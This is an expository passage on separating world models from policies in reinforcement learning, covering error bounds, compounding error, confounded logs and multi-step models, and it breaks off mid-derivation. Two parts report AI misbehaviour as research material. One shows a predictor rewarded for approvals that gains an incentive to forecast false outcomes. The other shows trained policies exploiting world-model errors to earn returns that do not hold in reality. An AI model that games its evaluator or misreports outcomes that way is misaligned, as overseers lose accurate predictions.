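# Can a world model be separated from the policy without losing usefulness or legibility?

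## World models, policies and what separating them means

A world model is a learned predictor of what an action will lead to in a given state. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses the action. Both terms are used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward. Some agents have only a policy. Others also have a world model, which they can use to test an action before taking it, and in some recent systems one network serves as both. If engineers can build the world model separately, or extract it later, other policies might be able to use it, and a person might be able to check what an agent's action will lead to before the agent takes it.

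World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. The term became popular after Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a game-playing agent inside a neural network's imitation of the game, drawing on work that Schmidhuber had begun in 1990. It now covers several kinds of system. World Labs, a company that builds such systems, sorts them into renderers that produce pixels for human eyes, simulators that produce a faithful state of the world, and planners that produce actions. A planner is what older work calls a policy. Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also counts video predictors that receive no action as input, though these average over the actions in their training data and so cannot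 compare one action with another. For questions about separation, the narrow definition works best, in which a world model takes a state and an action and produces the next state.

### The vocabulary, with a robot and a vase

Suppose a robot in a hall has to reach a delivery room through either a left or a right passage. One move takes it into either passage, and any action there takes it to the delivery room, so both routes take two moves. A vase in the left passage breaks when the robot enters. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the delivery room and 0 otherwise.

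The *state* is a full description of the situation, here the robot's position and the condition of the vase. The *transition function*, written $p(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. In this small world, every probability is 0 or 1. For example, turning left in the hall always leads to the left passage and a broken vase. A world model is a learned approximation of this function, and it often predicts the reward too. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state.

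The *return* is the sum of rewards that the agent collects, with later rewards discounted. At a *discount* of 0.9, a reward one move later counts for nine tenths as much. Starting from the hall, the robot earns 0 on its first move and 1 on its second, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, whichever passage it takes. The *value function* $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. It is 0.9 in the hall, 1 in either passage, and 0 in the delivery room, where the task is over.

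Agents with many states cannot read these values off by inspection. They use the *Bellman operator*, which replaces a guess $v$ at the value of each state with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),\; S' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, A)}\big[\, r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the discount. Repeating the operation brings any starting guess to the true value function. If the robot's guess is zero everywhere, the first application sets both passages to 1, the second sets the hall to 0.9, and further applications change nothing. An agent with a world model uses its learned $p$ and $r$ in the formula in place of the real ones. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model value equivalent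 if, for a chosen set of policies and functions, it gives the same results in this calculation as the real environment. The vase appears in the transition function but not in the reward, so "always left" and "always right" have exactly equal values, even though the vase's owner would see a difference between them.

*Planning* means choosing actions by comparing their predicted outcomes. A planner usually predicts several steps ahead by applying the model repeatedly, which produces a simulated sequence of states called a *rollout*. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves "trajectory" for sequences from the real environment. Each prediction in a rollout becomes the input to the next, so errors can grow, a problem called *compounding error*.

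Most agents receive camera images or text rather than the state itself, and an encoder network compresses these into a vector called the *latent state*. Zhu warns against confusing this learned vector with the environment's state, since the two need not correspond one to one. For example, the robot's latent state might contain no number that stands for the vase.

### Four senses of "separate"

Calling a world model separate from the policy can mean at least four things. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent shows that separation in one of these senses implies little about separation in the others.

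In the plainest sense, a world model and a policy are separate when they are different networks with **separate weights**, so an engineer can copy one without the other. In the car-racing version of Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, the world model consisted of a vision network of about 4.3 million parameters, which compressed each video frame into 32 numbers, and a recurrent network of about 420,000 parameters, which predicted the next frame's 32 numbers. The policy was a controller with only 867 parameters.

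A world model can also have a **separate training objective** from the policy. In the racing agent, the vision network learned to reconstruct frames and the recurrent network learned to predict codes, while only the controller received the reward. Later designs loosened this separation. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the Dreamer family of agents merged vision and memory into one jointly trained model, and another line of work replaced the prediction loss with one that depends on value. A model trained with a value-dependent loss can keep its own weights even though its training serves the planner. Oh describes a tradeoff in which training in stages often improves stability and interpretability, while joint training can produce compact representations adapted to the agent's behaviour.

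The reverse combination also exists, with one set of weights and one objective but two distinct predictions. Zhu shows why with the chain rule of probability. For a history $h_t$, a task $g$, an action $a_t$ and the next observation $o_{t+1}$,

$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g)$$

The first factor is a policy and the second is a world model. A language model trained to continue logs of observations and actions learns both through the same next-token objective. One can then write any action into the log and have the network predict what follows. This provides a world model without a separate network, but its predictions may be poor for actions that are rare in the training logs.

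The third sense is a model **usable by policies that did not collect its data**. The behaviour policy is the policy whose actions produced the training data. If it always sent the robot left, the model has no evidence about the passage on the right, and its predictions there are extrapolation. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, gives conditions under which the frequencies in a log show the effect of an action that a different policy chooses. The two most important are that the behaviour policy had some chance of taking every action in question in the circumstances in question, and that nothing outside the recorded history influences both the choice of action and its outcome.

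A log can violate the second condition without looking unusual. Suppose a cleaner sometimes removes the vase, and the robot's operator, who knows this, sends the robot left mostly on those days. If the log omits the cleaner, it will show many trips through the left passage and few broken vases. A model that fits this log perfectly will underestimate the risk to the vase under any policy that turns left regardless of the day. More data of the same kind would not help. Yu (2026) proved a general version of this in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, using a family of two-action environments. Every learner limited to observed behaviour, even one that knows the exact distribution of that behaviour, falls short of the best policy in at least one of these environments. After a single informative experiment, in which someone sets the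 action from outside, a learner can match the best policy in all of them.

Yu also warns against taking predictions alone as a sign of a usable world model. Some robot controllers predict a future scene and then infer the action that goes with it, without comparing the futures of different actions. Under idealised training on demonstrations, such a controller ends up with the same distribution of actions as one that copies the demonstrator directly.

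Separate weights give no protection against failure in this third sense. In a second experiment, in the shooting game VizDoom, Ha and Schmidhuber collected 10,000 episodes of random play, trained the model on them, and then trained the controller entirely inside the model. Here the model also learned to predict the agent's death, on which the score depends, so the objectives were less separate than in the racing game. With the randomness of the model's predictions set very low, the controller survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the simulated game, where the monsters had stopped firing. In the real game it lasted 193, fewer than the 210 that a random policy survived. With more randomness, the simulated score fell to 918 and the real score rose to 1,092. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could also read all the model's hidden states, which made the model's errors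 easier to find and exploit. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes changing conditions, which can carry a model away from its training data by accident, from a policy under optimisation, which produces the shift itself.

In the last sense, a model is separate if it **holds no goals of its own**. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a question-answering system like this, called Scientist AI, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalized the idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor assigns probabilities to statements in natural language, so it covers far more than transitions between states. They call it disinterested if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. They try to ensure this by making the training objective and updates depend only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions,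 never on what happens after someone uses a prediction.

The vase example shows why that might matter. Suppose the owner must approve each route, and training rewards the predictor for every approval. The predictor then has an incentive to forecast an intact vase, whether or not the forecast is true. Scoring the forecast only against a fixed record of what robots did to vases removes that incentive. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous predictor. The result depends heavily on those assumptions, one of which is that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. The argument doesn't cover ordinary mistakes or misuse, and someone could still build an agent around a predictor that has no goals. Their own design puts any agency the system needs in explicit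 outer code.

The third and fourth senses can conflict. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber recommend a loop in which the agent acts, the model learns from the new data, and the controller improves, because random behaviour never reaches the interesting parts of a difficult environment. The loop exposes the model to more of the environment, but it also feeds the consequences of using the model back into its training, which Bengio and colleagues rule out. Experiments that people design in advance, without the model's help, would probably satisfy both demands, but data collection would be slower and less targeted.

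### Three degrees of coupling

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys text world models, which predict, as text, the web page, terminal output or user reply that an action will produce. For agents built on language models, it describes three arrangements that differ in how much of the network the world model and the policy share.

In the least separated design, a single language model both predicts and acts, and the prompt alone determines which it does. In RAP, for example, one model proposes steps in a puzzle and predicts where each would lead, and a search procedure compares the results. This design needs no second network in deployment, and the two roles cannot come to describe a state differently. But errors in the world model carry directly into the policy's training, and the two tasks compete for the network's capacity, often without anyone noticing.

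The opposite design is a dedicated predictor that any agent can query. Developers can scale the predictor and the policy independently, and one predictor can serve many policies. The drawback is that the policy has to accept states in exactly the form the predictor emits, and a small change in wording or level of detail can degrade rollouts with no visible error. An intermediate design uses a shared backbone with a separate adapter or prompt for each role. It keeps a common description of states and allows separate training signals, but developers have to balance two losses.

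Li and colleagues find full sharing efficient when only one agent will ever use the model, and decoupling worthwhile when people want to query, test or reuse the model on its own. However, their scale mostly measures how separate the weights are. A fully decoupled predictor that has learned from one agent's logs can still be useless to an agent that behaves differently. A tightly coupled system may also stop producing predictions altogether. Zhu cites Fast-WAM, a robot controller that learned to predict video and actions together but generates no future frames when in use. It performs competitively, but observers have no forecast to examine.

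### Accuracy, usefulness and legibility

Three measures help to judge what a separation achieves. *Accuracy* is how closely the model's predictions match what happens. *Usefulness* is how well a policy planned or trained inside the model performs in the real environment, including a policy that did not collect the model's training data. *Legibility* is how well a person can read the model's states and predictions and find its errors.

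A world model's more accurate prediction can be less useful to the policy. Li and colleagues report a case from a simulated web shop in which a predicted page closely resembled the real one in wording and meaning but lacked the product the agent was meant to buy. Another prediction looked much less like the real page but kept the product, and it still led to the right action. Zhu adds that small errors in places the policy visits can matter more than large ones elsewhere. One direct test of usefulness is to measure what share of the action sequences that succeed in the model also succeed in reality. Li and colleagues found that this share stays high in structured text environments and drops in open-ended ones.

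Legibility depends heavily on format. People can read and edit a text prediction, whereas a latent state has no built-in meaning for them. A decoder that turns latent states back into pictures helps somewhat, although Ha and Schmidhuber's sometimes showed the wrong number of monsters. Readable output can also be false. A model of the robot's hall might print "robot in left passage, vase intact" when the vase is broken. For a robot that earns reward only by delivering, that model is as useful as a perfect one, but anyone who reads the line and then looks into the passage will catch the mistake.

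## One-step models: free of the policy in principle, inaccurate over long horizons

A one-step model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a planner applies it repeatedly to look further ahead. If the model is exact and the state contains everything that affects the future, these short predictions are enough to work out what any policy will lead to. The probability of a whole sequence of states and actions splits into factors:

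$$P(s_1, a_1, s_2, \dots, s_H) = p(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{H-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Only the factors written $\pi$ depend on the policy, so we can evaluate a different policy by replacing those factors and keeping $p$ the same. In the robot's hall, a correct one-step model predicts a broken vase for "always left", an intact one for "always right", and a broken vase half the time for a robot that tosses a coin. The model needs correct entries for both passages, but it doesn't need data from any particular one of the three policies.

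Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a learned model can be used to evaluate policies other than the one that generated its data, whereas a value function stays tied to that policy. This makes the one-step model the natural candidate for separation.

Both conditions are hard to meet, however. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of incomplete observation. Deleting a file in a terminal may print nothing, yet a later command to display that file should return an error. A model given only the current screen cannot predict the error. It also needs the history or a running record of what has changed.

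Exactness is harder still, and the classic result on inexact models is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002. If the rewards are known, it bounds the gap between a policy's value in the model and its value in reality:

$$|\hat v_\pi - v_\pi| \le \frac{\gamma\, \epsilon\, R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\epsilon$ is the model's largest error in transition probabilities over all states and actions. With rewards of at most 1, the bound is 45 times $\epsilon$ at a discount of 0.9 and 4,950 times $\epsilon$ at 0.99. The bound holds for every policy, which is consistent with separating the model from the policy, but nobody can determine $\epsilon$ from logged data.

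Luo and colleagues therefore give a second version that uses the average error on the behaviour policy's data, which engineers can estimate. This version adds a term that grows with the difference between the new policy and the behaviour policy, and the term remains even if the model fits its data perfectly. A learned one-step model is thus independent of the behaviour policy only to the extent that it is accurate outside that policy's data.

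### How errors grow in a rollout

Suppose the robot drives down a corridor and the state is its distance from the centre line. The real robot stays on the line. The model places it 1 cm too far to the right at every step, even when the model's input is correct.

At the first step the input is the robot's true position, so the prediction is off by 1 cm. At the second step the input is the model's own prediction, which is already off by 1 cm, and the model adds another 1 cm. How the error grows from there depends on the slope of the corridor floor. On a level floor, where a deviation persists unchanged, the error after ten steps is 10 cm. If the floor slopes towards the centre and halves any deviation at each step, the error never reaches 2 cm. If it slopes away from the centre and enlarges any deviation by a fifth at each step, the error after ten steps is 26 cm.

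In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) attribute compounding error to the interaction between an imperfect model and, from the second step on, an inaccurate input. A rollout may even put the robot in an impossible state, such as halfway inside a wall. Since no training example started there, the model's own error is likely to increase as well. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a project on small drones, separates the two sources by dividing the error of a rollout by the error of the same model when it receives the true past states. The further this ratio is above 1, the more error comes from feeding predictions back. In the corridor that slopes away from the centre, the ratio would be 26 at the tenth step.

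For a policy's total reward over $H$ steps, without discounting, Asadi and colleagues prove this bound:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}\big[V_H - \hat V_H\big]\right| \le L \sum_{h=1}^{H-1} (H-h)\, \epsilon_h$$

$V_H$ is the value in the real environment and $\hat V_H$ is the value in the model. $\epsilon_h$ is the model's expected error at step $h$ when its input is correct, and $L$ limits how fast the reward can change with the state. Each error is weighted by $H-h$ because an error at step $h$ can affect each of the $H-h$ rewards after it. With a horizon of 10, the weights run from 9 down to 1 and add up to 45. If the error is 0.01 at each step and $L$ is 1, the bound is 45 × 0.01 = 0.45. With a horizon of 20, the weights add up to 190 and the bound is 1.90, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the bound. The bound in the simulation lemma grows in the same way. A discount of 0.9 corresponds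 to an effective horizon of 10, which is why 45 appeared there too.

The level corridor reaches this bound exactly. If the reward is the robot's position in metres, the errors of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.09 add up to 0.45. In the corridor that magnifies deviations, they add up to about 0.80. The formula has no term for magnification, so it suits environments where an error persists or shrinks. It also assumes deterministic transitions and uses the model's error on states that the evaluated policy visits, which may be rare in the training data. The corresponding bound for a multi-step model doesn't include the weight $H-h$, but such a model has its own drawback.

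### Measured errors, from simulated robots to language models

The corridor's three slopes match the main result of an older study. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) trained one-step models on an artificial system with adjustable stability, on three simulated robot tasks, and on data from a real drone and four-legged robot. The system's own dynamics affected the error most. In stable versions of the artificial system the error soon levelled off, while in unstable ones it grew too fast to plot. Random noise raised the error but did not make it grow faster. Adding state variables did not make it grow faster either, as long as the dynamics were held fixed. Changing the type of network helped in some environments and hurt in others.

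The error usually levelled off after the predictions had become useless for control. One of the strongest baselines simply predicted zero for everything, which gave it a competitive long-run error but made it useless for planning.

In *SmallWorlds* (2025), a more recent study of simulated physics, a model called MoSim had relatively low error over short horizons and exponentially growing error over long ones. But on a task with a spinning object, errors fell over time, probably because the object came to rest.

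Video models also drift. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), a benchmark from the PAN team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gave eight video generators and world models the same starting images and the same nine rounds of instructions. All of them became less consistent over the rounds. WAN 2.1, a video generator, fell from about 90% to 30%, and most of the others were below 75% after five or six rounds. The team's own world model declined least, from 87.0 to 69.9 according to *PAN* (2025). But these scores measure whether a video's content and style stay consistent. They don't compare the video with a recording of what would really have happened, so a model could score well on a consistent video that predicts the wrong future.

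Robot recordings allow a stricter test. *Rollback* (2026) took the actions from eight failed attempts at a task with a real robot, replayed them five times each in a video world model, and compared the predictions with the original footage. Over rollouts of 150 to 275 frames, the average pixel error rose from 6.8 in the first quarter to 11.8 in the last. This growth is far from exponential, but pixel error is a poor measure of whether the objects that matter ended up in the right place. According to *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (2026), simply scaling up the training data does not effectively reduce compounding error in video models that generate step by step.

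For language models, Long and colleagues measured usefulness directly, by having an agent act inside the world model and then replaying its actions in the real environment. They used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and SciWorld, a text game set in a science laboratory. They compared their own system, Trace2Env, with a language model that was only prompted to act as the environment. Trace2Env consults a rulebook compiled from past interactions and keeps an explicit record of the current state.

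| Environment and world model | Success in the real environment | Success inside the world model | Success when replayed for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompted model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

A single wrong prediction, rather than a long chain of small errors, could be enough to cause the gap between 97% and 3%. In one case the agent tried to put down a tissue box with a command that the game does not support. The prompted model described a successful placement and kept its later predictions consistent with it, so the agent appeared to complete the task in a state that the real game had never reached. The transcript would have seemed coherent to any reader. Trace2Env correctly predicted that nothing would happen, and the agent went on to find the valid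 command.

Training a language model on real interactions can also close most of the gap, at least in orderly environments. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model whose predictions exactly matched the next ALFWorld observation 99.9% of the time. When their actions were replayed in the real game, agents that had acted inside the model succeeded 96% as often as agents that had played the real game from the start. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the corresponding figures were 79% and 67%. One-step accuracy does not reliably predict relative success on replay. In TextWorld, another text game, the model exactly matched the observation only 71% of the time, yet the replay ratio was 92%, partly because a correct prediction in different words counts as a miss.

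### How the behaviour policy gets into the model

The averages hide differences between agents, which show how a one-step model can depend on a policy that is not one of its inputs. The plainest cause is **coverage**. Lambert and colleagues found that a model's accuracy follows the distribution of its training data, which need not match the task. Li and colleagues trained one SciWorld model on 4,000 runs by a single agent, GPT-4o, and another on 1,000 runs by each of four agents. For GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that contributed no data to either model, the ratio of replayed to real success rose from 0.49 with the first model to 0.81 with the second. Both models had the same amount of data, so the improvement came from the variety of behaviour. Across the four agents that contributed no data, the average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91, though for one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.92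 to 0.82.

The example behind Yu's theorem on experiments shows how much a learner can lose when the behaviour policy never takes some action. A demonstrator always takes action 0, which gives a reward of ½. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in one possible environment and 0 in another, but the logs from the two are identical because the demonstrator never takes it. A learner who picks action 1 with probability $p$ loses $(1-p)/2$ on average in the first environment and $p/2$ in the second, so whatever $p$ is, one of these losses is at least ¼. A learner who copies the demonstrator loses ½ in the first environment.

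**Confounding** is harder to spot, because it can occur even when every action appears often in the log. A model trained on a log learns $p(Y \mid H, A = a)$, the distribution of outcomes $Y$ in cases where the behaviour policy chose $a$ after history $H$. Comparing policies requires $P(Y \mid H, do(A = a))$, where $do(A = a)$ is the causal inference notation for setting the action to $a$ from outside, whatever the behaviour policy would have chosen.

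Yu uses a coin toss to show that a model can fit its log perfectly and still mispredict the effect of an action. A demonstrator sees a fair toss, which the log omits, and takes action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. In one environment, the outcome equals the action. In another, the outcome is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and the action has no effect. In both logs, about half the entries are action 1 followed by outcome 1, and the rest are action 0 followed by outcome 0. A model that fits either log perfectly predicts outcome 1 with certainty after action 1. If someone forces action 1 regardless of the coin, that prediction is always right in the first environment but right only half the time in the second.

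The coin corresponds to the cleaner who sometimes removes the vase. The problem disappears if the behaviour policy acts at random or uses only information in the log. Complete logs from a software agent should therefore be fairly safe from this problem. Demonstrations by people are riskier because people notice things that no sensor records.

Even a model that is causally correct wherever it has data is open to **exploitation**, which *RENEW* (2026) describes as a policy finding transitions that the model gets wrong and using them to earn a high return that doesn't carry over to reality. The standard example is the VizDoom controller that lasted ten times longer in its simulated game than in the real one. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it had learned to extinguish incoming fireballs, which the real game does not allow. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order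 RL* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy for grabbing a box exploited its model in a similar way. In one simulated run, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, an invisible force pulled the box towards a hand still some distance away.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and sets of policies that include every small variation on some policy. On such a set, a model must either rank all policies exactly as the real environment does, rate them all as equal, or reverse at least one pair. A model therefore cannot miss only some of the differences between policies without reversing others, even if all the policies are close to the best.

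Many of these reversals will be tiny, so the paper also asks when large ones are impossible. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states for any state and action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No two policies can then differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality and by more than $\varepsilon$ the other way in the model, as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

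$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and an error $\delta$ of 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it about ninefold, to 101 steps, requires a model a hundred times as accurate, with an error of 0.0001. The theorem shows that reversals exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Still, an optimiser searches for high predicted returns, so it selects for errors that inflate those returns.

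The usual repair is to run the exploiting policy in the real environment and retrain the model on the result. This fixed both of the model errors that the humanoid policy had exploited. In *Rollback*, updating the world model alongside the policy likewise cut the model's average pixel error from 19.52 to 12.96 over 64 recorded episodes. But running a flawed plan for real is less acceptable when it could break something than when a robot just grasps at air. The retrained model is also most reliable in the situations that policy reached, so the next policy may exploit other errors.

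### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers have several ways to limit compounding error and exploitation in advance. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several of them help but none eliminates compounding error.

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short and start them from real states. MBPO, an algorithm from 2019, branches off from states the agent has visited, so each new branch starts with a correct input and inherits no error. Luo and colleagues say such methods keep rollouts under about ten steps because error grows quadratically. A related remedy feeds real observations into the rollout. In WebShop, giving the world model real search results raised the replay ratio for GPT-4o from 56% to nearly 100%, but this only works if the real search engine is available during the simulation.

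Lambert and colleagues remark that MBPO, which uses short rollouts, gives up much of the model's potential for predicting the future. A ten-step rollout can't show an overseer whether an action does damage after fifty steps. A planner can add a value function to estimate the return beyond the cutoff, but a value function is specific to a policy, so this brings back some of the policy dependence that the one-step model avoided.

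Longer rollouts can also train better policies. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found this within the range of lengths tested, for robots rewarded only on success. Longer rollouts probably help because they are more likely to reach a success the policy can learn from. But the model has to stay accurate long enough. In the same paper, a baseline model's predictions looked about as good as the other models' at first but were severely corrupted by step 100.

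Another common remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately on the same data. Where the models disagree, the planner treats the prediction as uncertain and can avoid the action or end the rollout. MBPO used five models. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) found ensembles that small inadequate for long rollouts and used 100 models, run in parallel to keep the computation manageable. It also normalised each network's internal values, which limits how far a prediction can move in one step, so the predicted state can drift from its starting point at most in proportion to the number of steps.

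Disagreement reveals only errors that the models do not share. A hundred models trained on the log that omits the cleaner will all wrongly predict that the left passage is fairly safe for the vase. Penalties based on disagreement can fail for other reasons too. A person who wants to inspect the prediction must also read a hundred predictions instead of one.

Another option is to train the model on its own outputs, which Asadi and colleagues call "hallucination". The model runs forward for a few steps, then learns to predict the real next state in the log from each state it predicted. In the corridor, it would learn to return to 0 from its mistaken prediction of 1 cm. The PAN team credits one such method, self-forcing, for how slowly its model's predictions get worse.

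Training on corrected rollouts can make the model worse at one-step prediction. The model learns to predict a jump from 1 cm off the line back to the centre, but a real robot in that position would not make that jump. The corrections also tie the model to the policy that produced the log, because they cover only the mistakes that come up in training, and those depend on the logged actions. A different policy will lead the model into different mistakes, which it has not learned to correct.

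## Multi-step models: longer reach, more dependence on the policy

A multi-step model predicts a later state directly, without first predicting the steps in between. This avoids at least some of the error that compounds over a rollout. However, the state fifty steps from now depends on fifty actions, so the model needs some information about all of them. Its designers can give it a list of the actions, train it on the outcomes of a single fixed policy, or add a description of the policy to its inputs. This choice determines which policies the model can be used with afterwards.

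| Condition | What goes in | What comes out | Can a new policy use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sequence of actions | The current state and a list of actions | The state after the last action | Yes, if the data contain similar sequences |
| One fixed policy | The current state and the next action | States that the policy will visit later | No, it needs a new model |
| A family of policies | The current state, the next action, a code for the policy and sometimes a horizon | States that this policy will visit later | Only if it belongs to the family |

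Multi-step models let a planner treat a whole stretch of behaviour as one step and ignore what happens during it, which is called *abstraction in time*. Sutton, Precup and Singh gave the idea its standard form in 1999 with *options*. An option is a policy with a rule for when to stop, such as "follow the corridor until you reach a door". A model of the option predicts where a robot will be when it stops, so a planner can compare options as if they were single actions.

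### Conditioning on a sequence of actions

M3, the multi-step model of Asadi and colleagues, consists of $H$ separate predictors. One takes the current state and a single action, another takes the current state and two actions, and so on up to $H$ actions. All of them start from the real first state $s_1$:

$$\hat s_{h+1} = \hat T_h(s_1, a_1, \dots, a_h), \qquad a_{h+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s_{h+1})$$

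To simulate a policy, we let it choose $a_1$ in the real state and use $\hat T_1$ to predict the next state. Given that prediction, the policy chooses $a_2$. Then $\hat T_2$ receives the real first state again and both actions. The model never receives its own predictions as input. We can simulate any policy this way, because the model needs only the first state and the actions.

For the total reward over $H$ steps, Asadi and colleagues prove a bound without the weight $H-h$ that appears in the one-step case:

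$$\left|\mathbb{E}\big[V_H - \hat V_H\big]\right| \le L \sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \epsilon^{(h)}$$

Here $\epsilon^{(h)}$ is the expected error of the predictor that looks $h$ steps ahead. With a horizon of 10, $L = 1$ and an error of 0.01 for every predictor, the bound is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The one-step bound was 45 × 0.01 = 0.45.

The improvement depends on the error growing slowly with $h$. If the error grows in proportion to $h$, and the nine-step predictor is off by 0.09, the sum is again 0.45 and the advantage disappears. Asadi and colleagues show that the condition holds for a small network with bounded weights. Even for that network, one part of the bound grows with the square of the horizon, and they assume that the training error is the same for every predictor.

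The proof also assumes that the policy acts in a predicted state exactly as it would in the true one. This can fail because the policy still receives the model's errors as input, although the model itself no longer does. In the corridor, suppose $\hat T_1$ places the robot 1 cm to the right of the centre line. A policy that corrects its course will then steer left, although the real robot would have driven straight. Even if $\hat T_2$ is perfect, it will predict the result of an action that the real robot would not take.

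Randomness causes a further problem. In a small grid world with a randomly moving ghost, a deterministic multi-step model predicted that the ghost would stay still, because the ghost's possible moves averaged out to no movement. A version with several predictors for each horizon learned the two-step behaviour almost perfectly from 100 episodes of random play.

Asadi and colleagues tested M3 on three standard control tasks: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft). The agent acted in the real environment and used the model only to improve its value estimates, with five simulated rollouts at a time and a horizon of at most eight steps. Over 100 runs, agents with M3 matched or outperformed agents with a one-step model on all three tasks. Training took $H$ times as much computation, but total running time less than doubled.

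*Towards a Simple Approach to Multi-step Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, found an exception in Acrobot, where the one-step model was more accurate at short horizons. It also tested the models on the video game Breakout. The one-step model was accurate for about three frames, but after ten it misplaced the ball in every test example. The multi-step model still placed the paddle correctly after ten frames, and sometimes the ball.

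These tests don't settle when the extra predictors are worth having, but *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does so for stable linear systems, which are simple enough to compare exactly. If the model observes the full state, the one-step model has the lowest error once there is plenty of data. Both kinds of error shrink in proportion to the amount of data, but a multi-step model has separate parameters for every step ahead, and one term in its error has an extra factor of $H$. The ranking can reverse if the model observes only part of the state and treats it as the whole. A one-step model then has a bias that more data cannot remove, and predicting each later step directly can reduce that bias considerably. So, at least in linear systems, compounding error alone is not enough reason to give up a one-step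 model.

Long action sequences are also harder to cover with data. With four possible actions there are about a million sequences of ten, and most logs will contain only a tiny share of them. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park et al., 2025) deals with this by restricting the policy. Its model takes a block of actions and predicts the state at the end of the block, and the next block starts from that predicted state. With blocks of ten, a 100-step rollout needs only ten predictions. The method produced rollouts of more than 100 steps, learned from as many as 100 million recorded transitions, and outperformed other model-based methods that learn from a fixed log.

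However, a separate network that imitates the behaviour policy limits the agent's choice to a few proposed blocks, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. This keeps the model's inputs close to its training data and prevents the agent from exploiting the model's errors on inputs further away.

### Conditioning on one fixed policy

An agent that reacts to what it sees has no list of its next hundred actions. If the designers fix the policy instead, the model can learn where that policy leads, including its reactions along the way. The usual mathematical object for this is the *successor measure*, the discounted distribution of the states that a policy will visit:

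$$m^\pi_\gamma(X \mid s, a) = (1-\gamma)\big[P_1(X) + \gamma P_2(X) + \gamma^2 P_3(X) + \cdots\big]$$

Here $X$ is any set of states, and $P_k(X)$ is the probability that the agent is in $X$ after $k$ steps if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. If the agent stopped after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, the successor measure would be the probability that it stops in $X$. It would stop after $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, or 100 steps at a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$.

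Suppose the robot in the hall follows the policy "always left" with a discount of 0.9, and after its delivery it moves to an end state and stays there. It stops in the left passage with probability 0.1, in the delivery room with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and in the end state with the remaining 0.81. The vase is broken in all three states.

The value of an action is the average reward under this distribution, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a reward of 1 in the delivery room, that gives 10 × 0.09 = 0.9, as before. The vase's owner could put in a reward that penalises broken vases and recompute the value without retraining anything. A successor measure is thus independent of the reward, unlike a value function, but it still belongs to one policy. The policy's role is visible in the successor measure's own Bellman equation:

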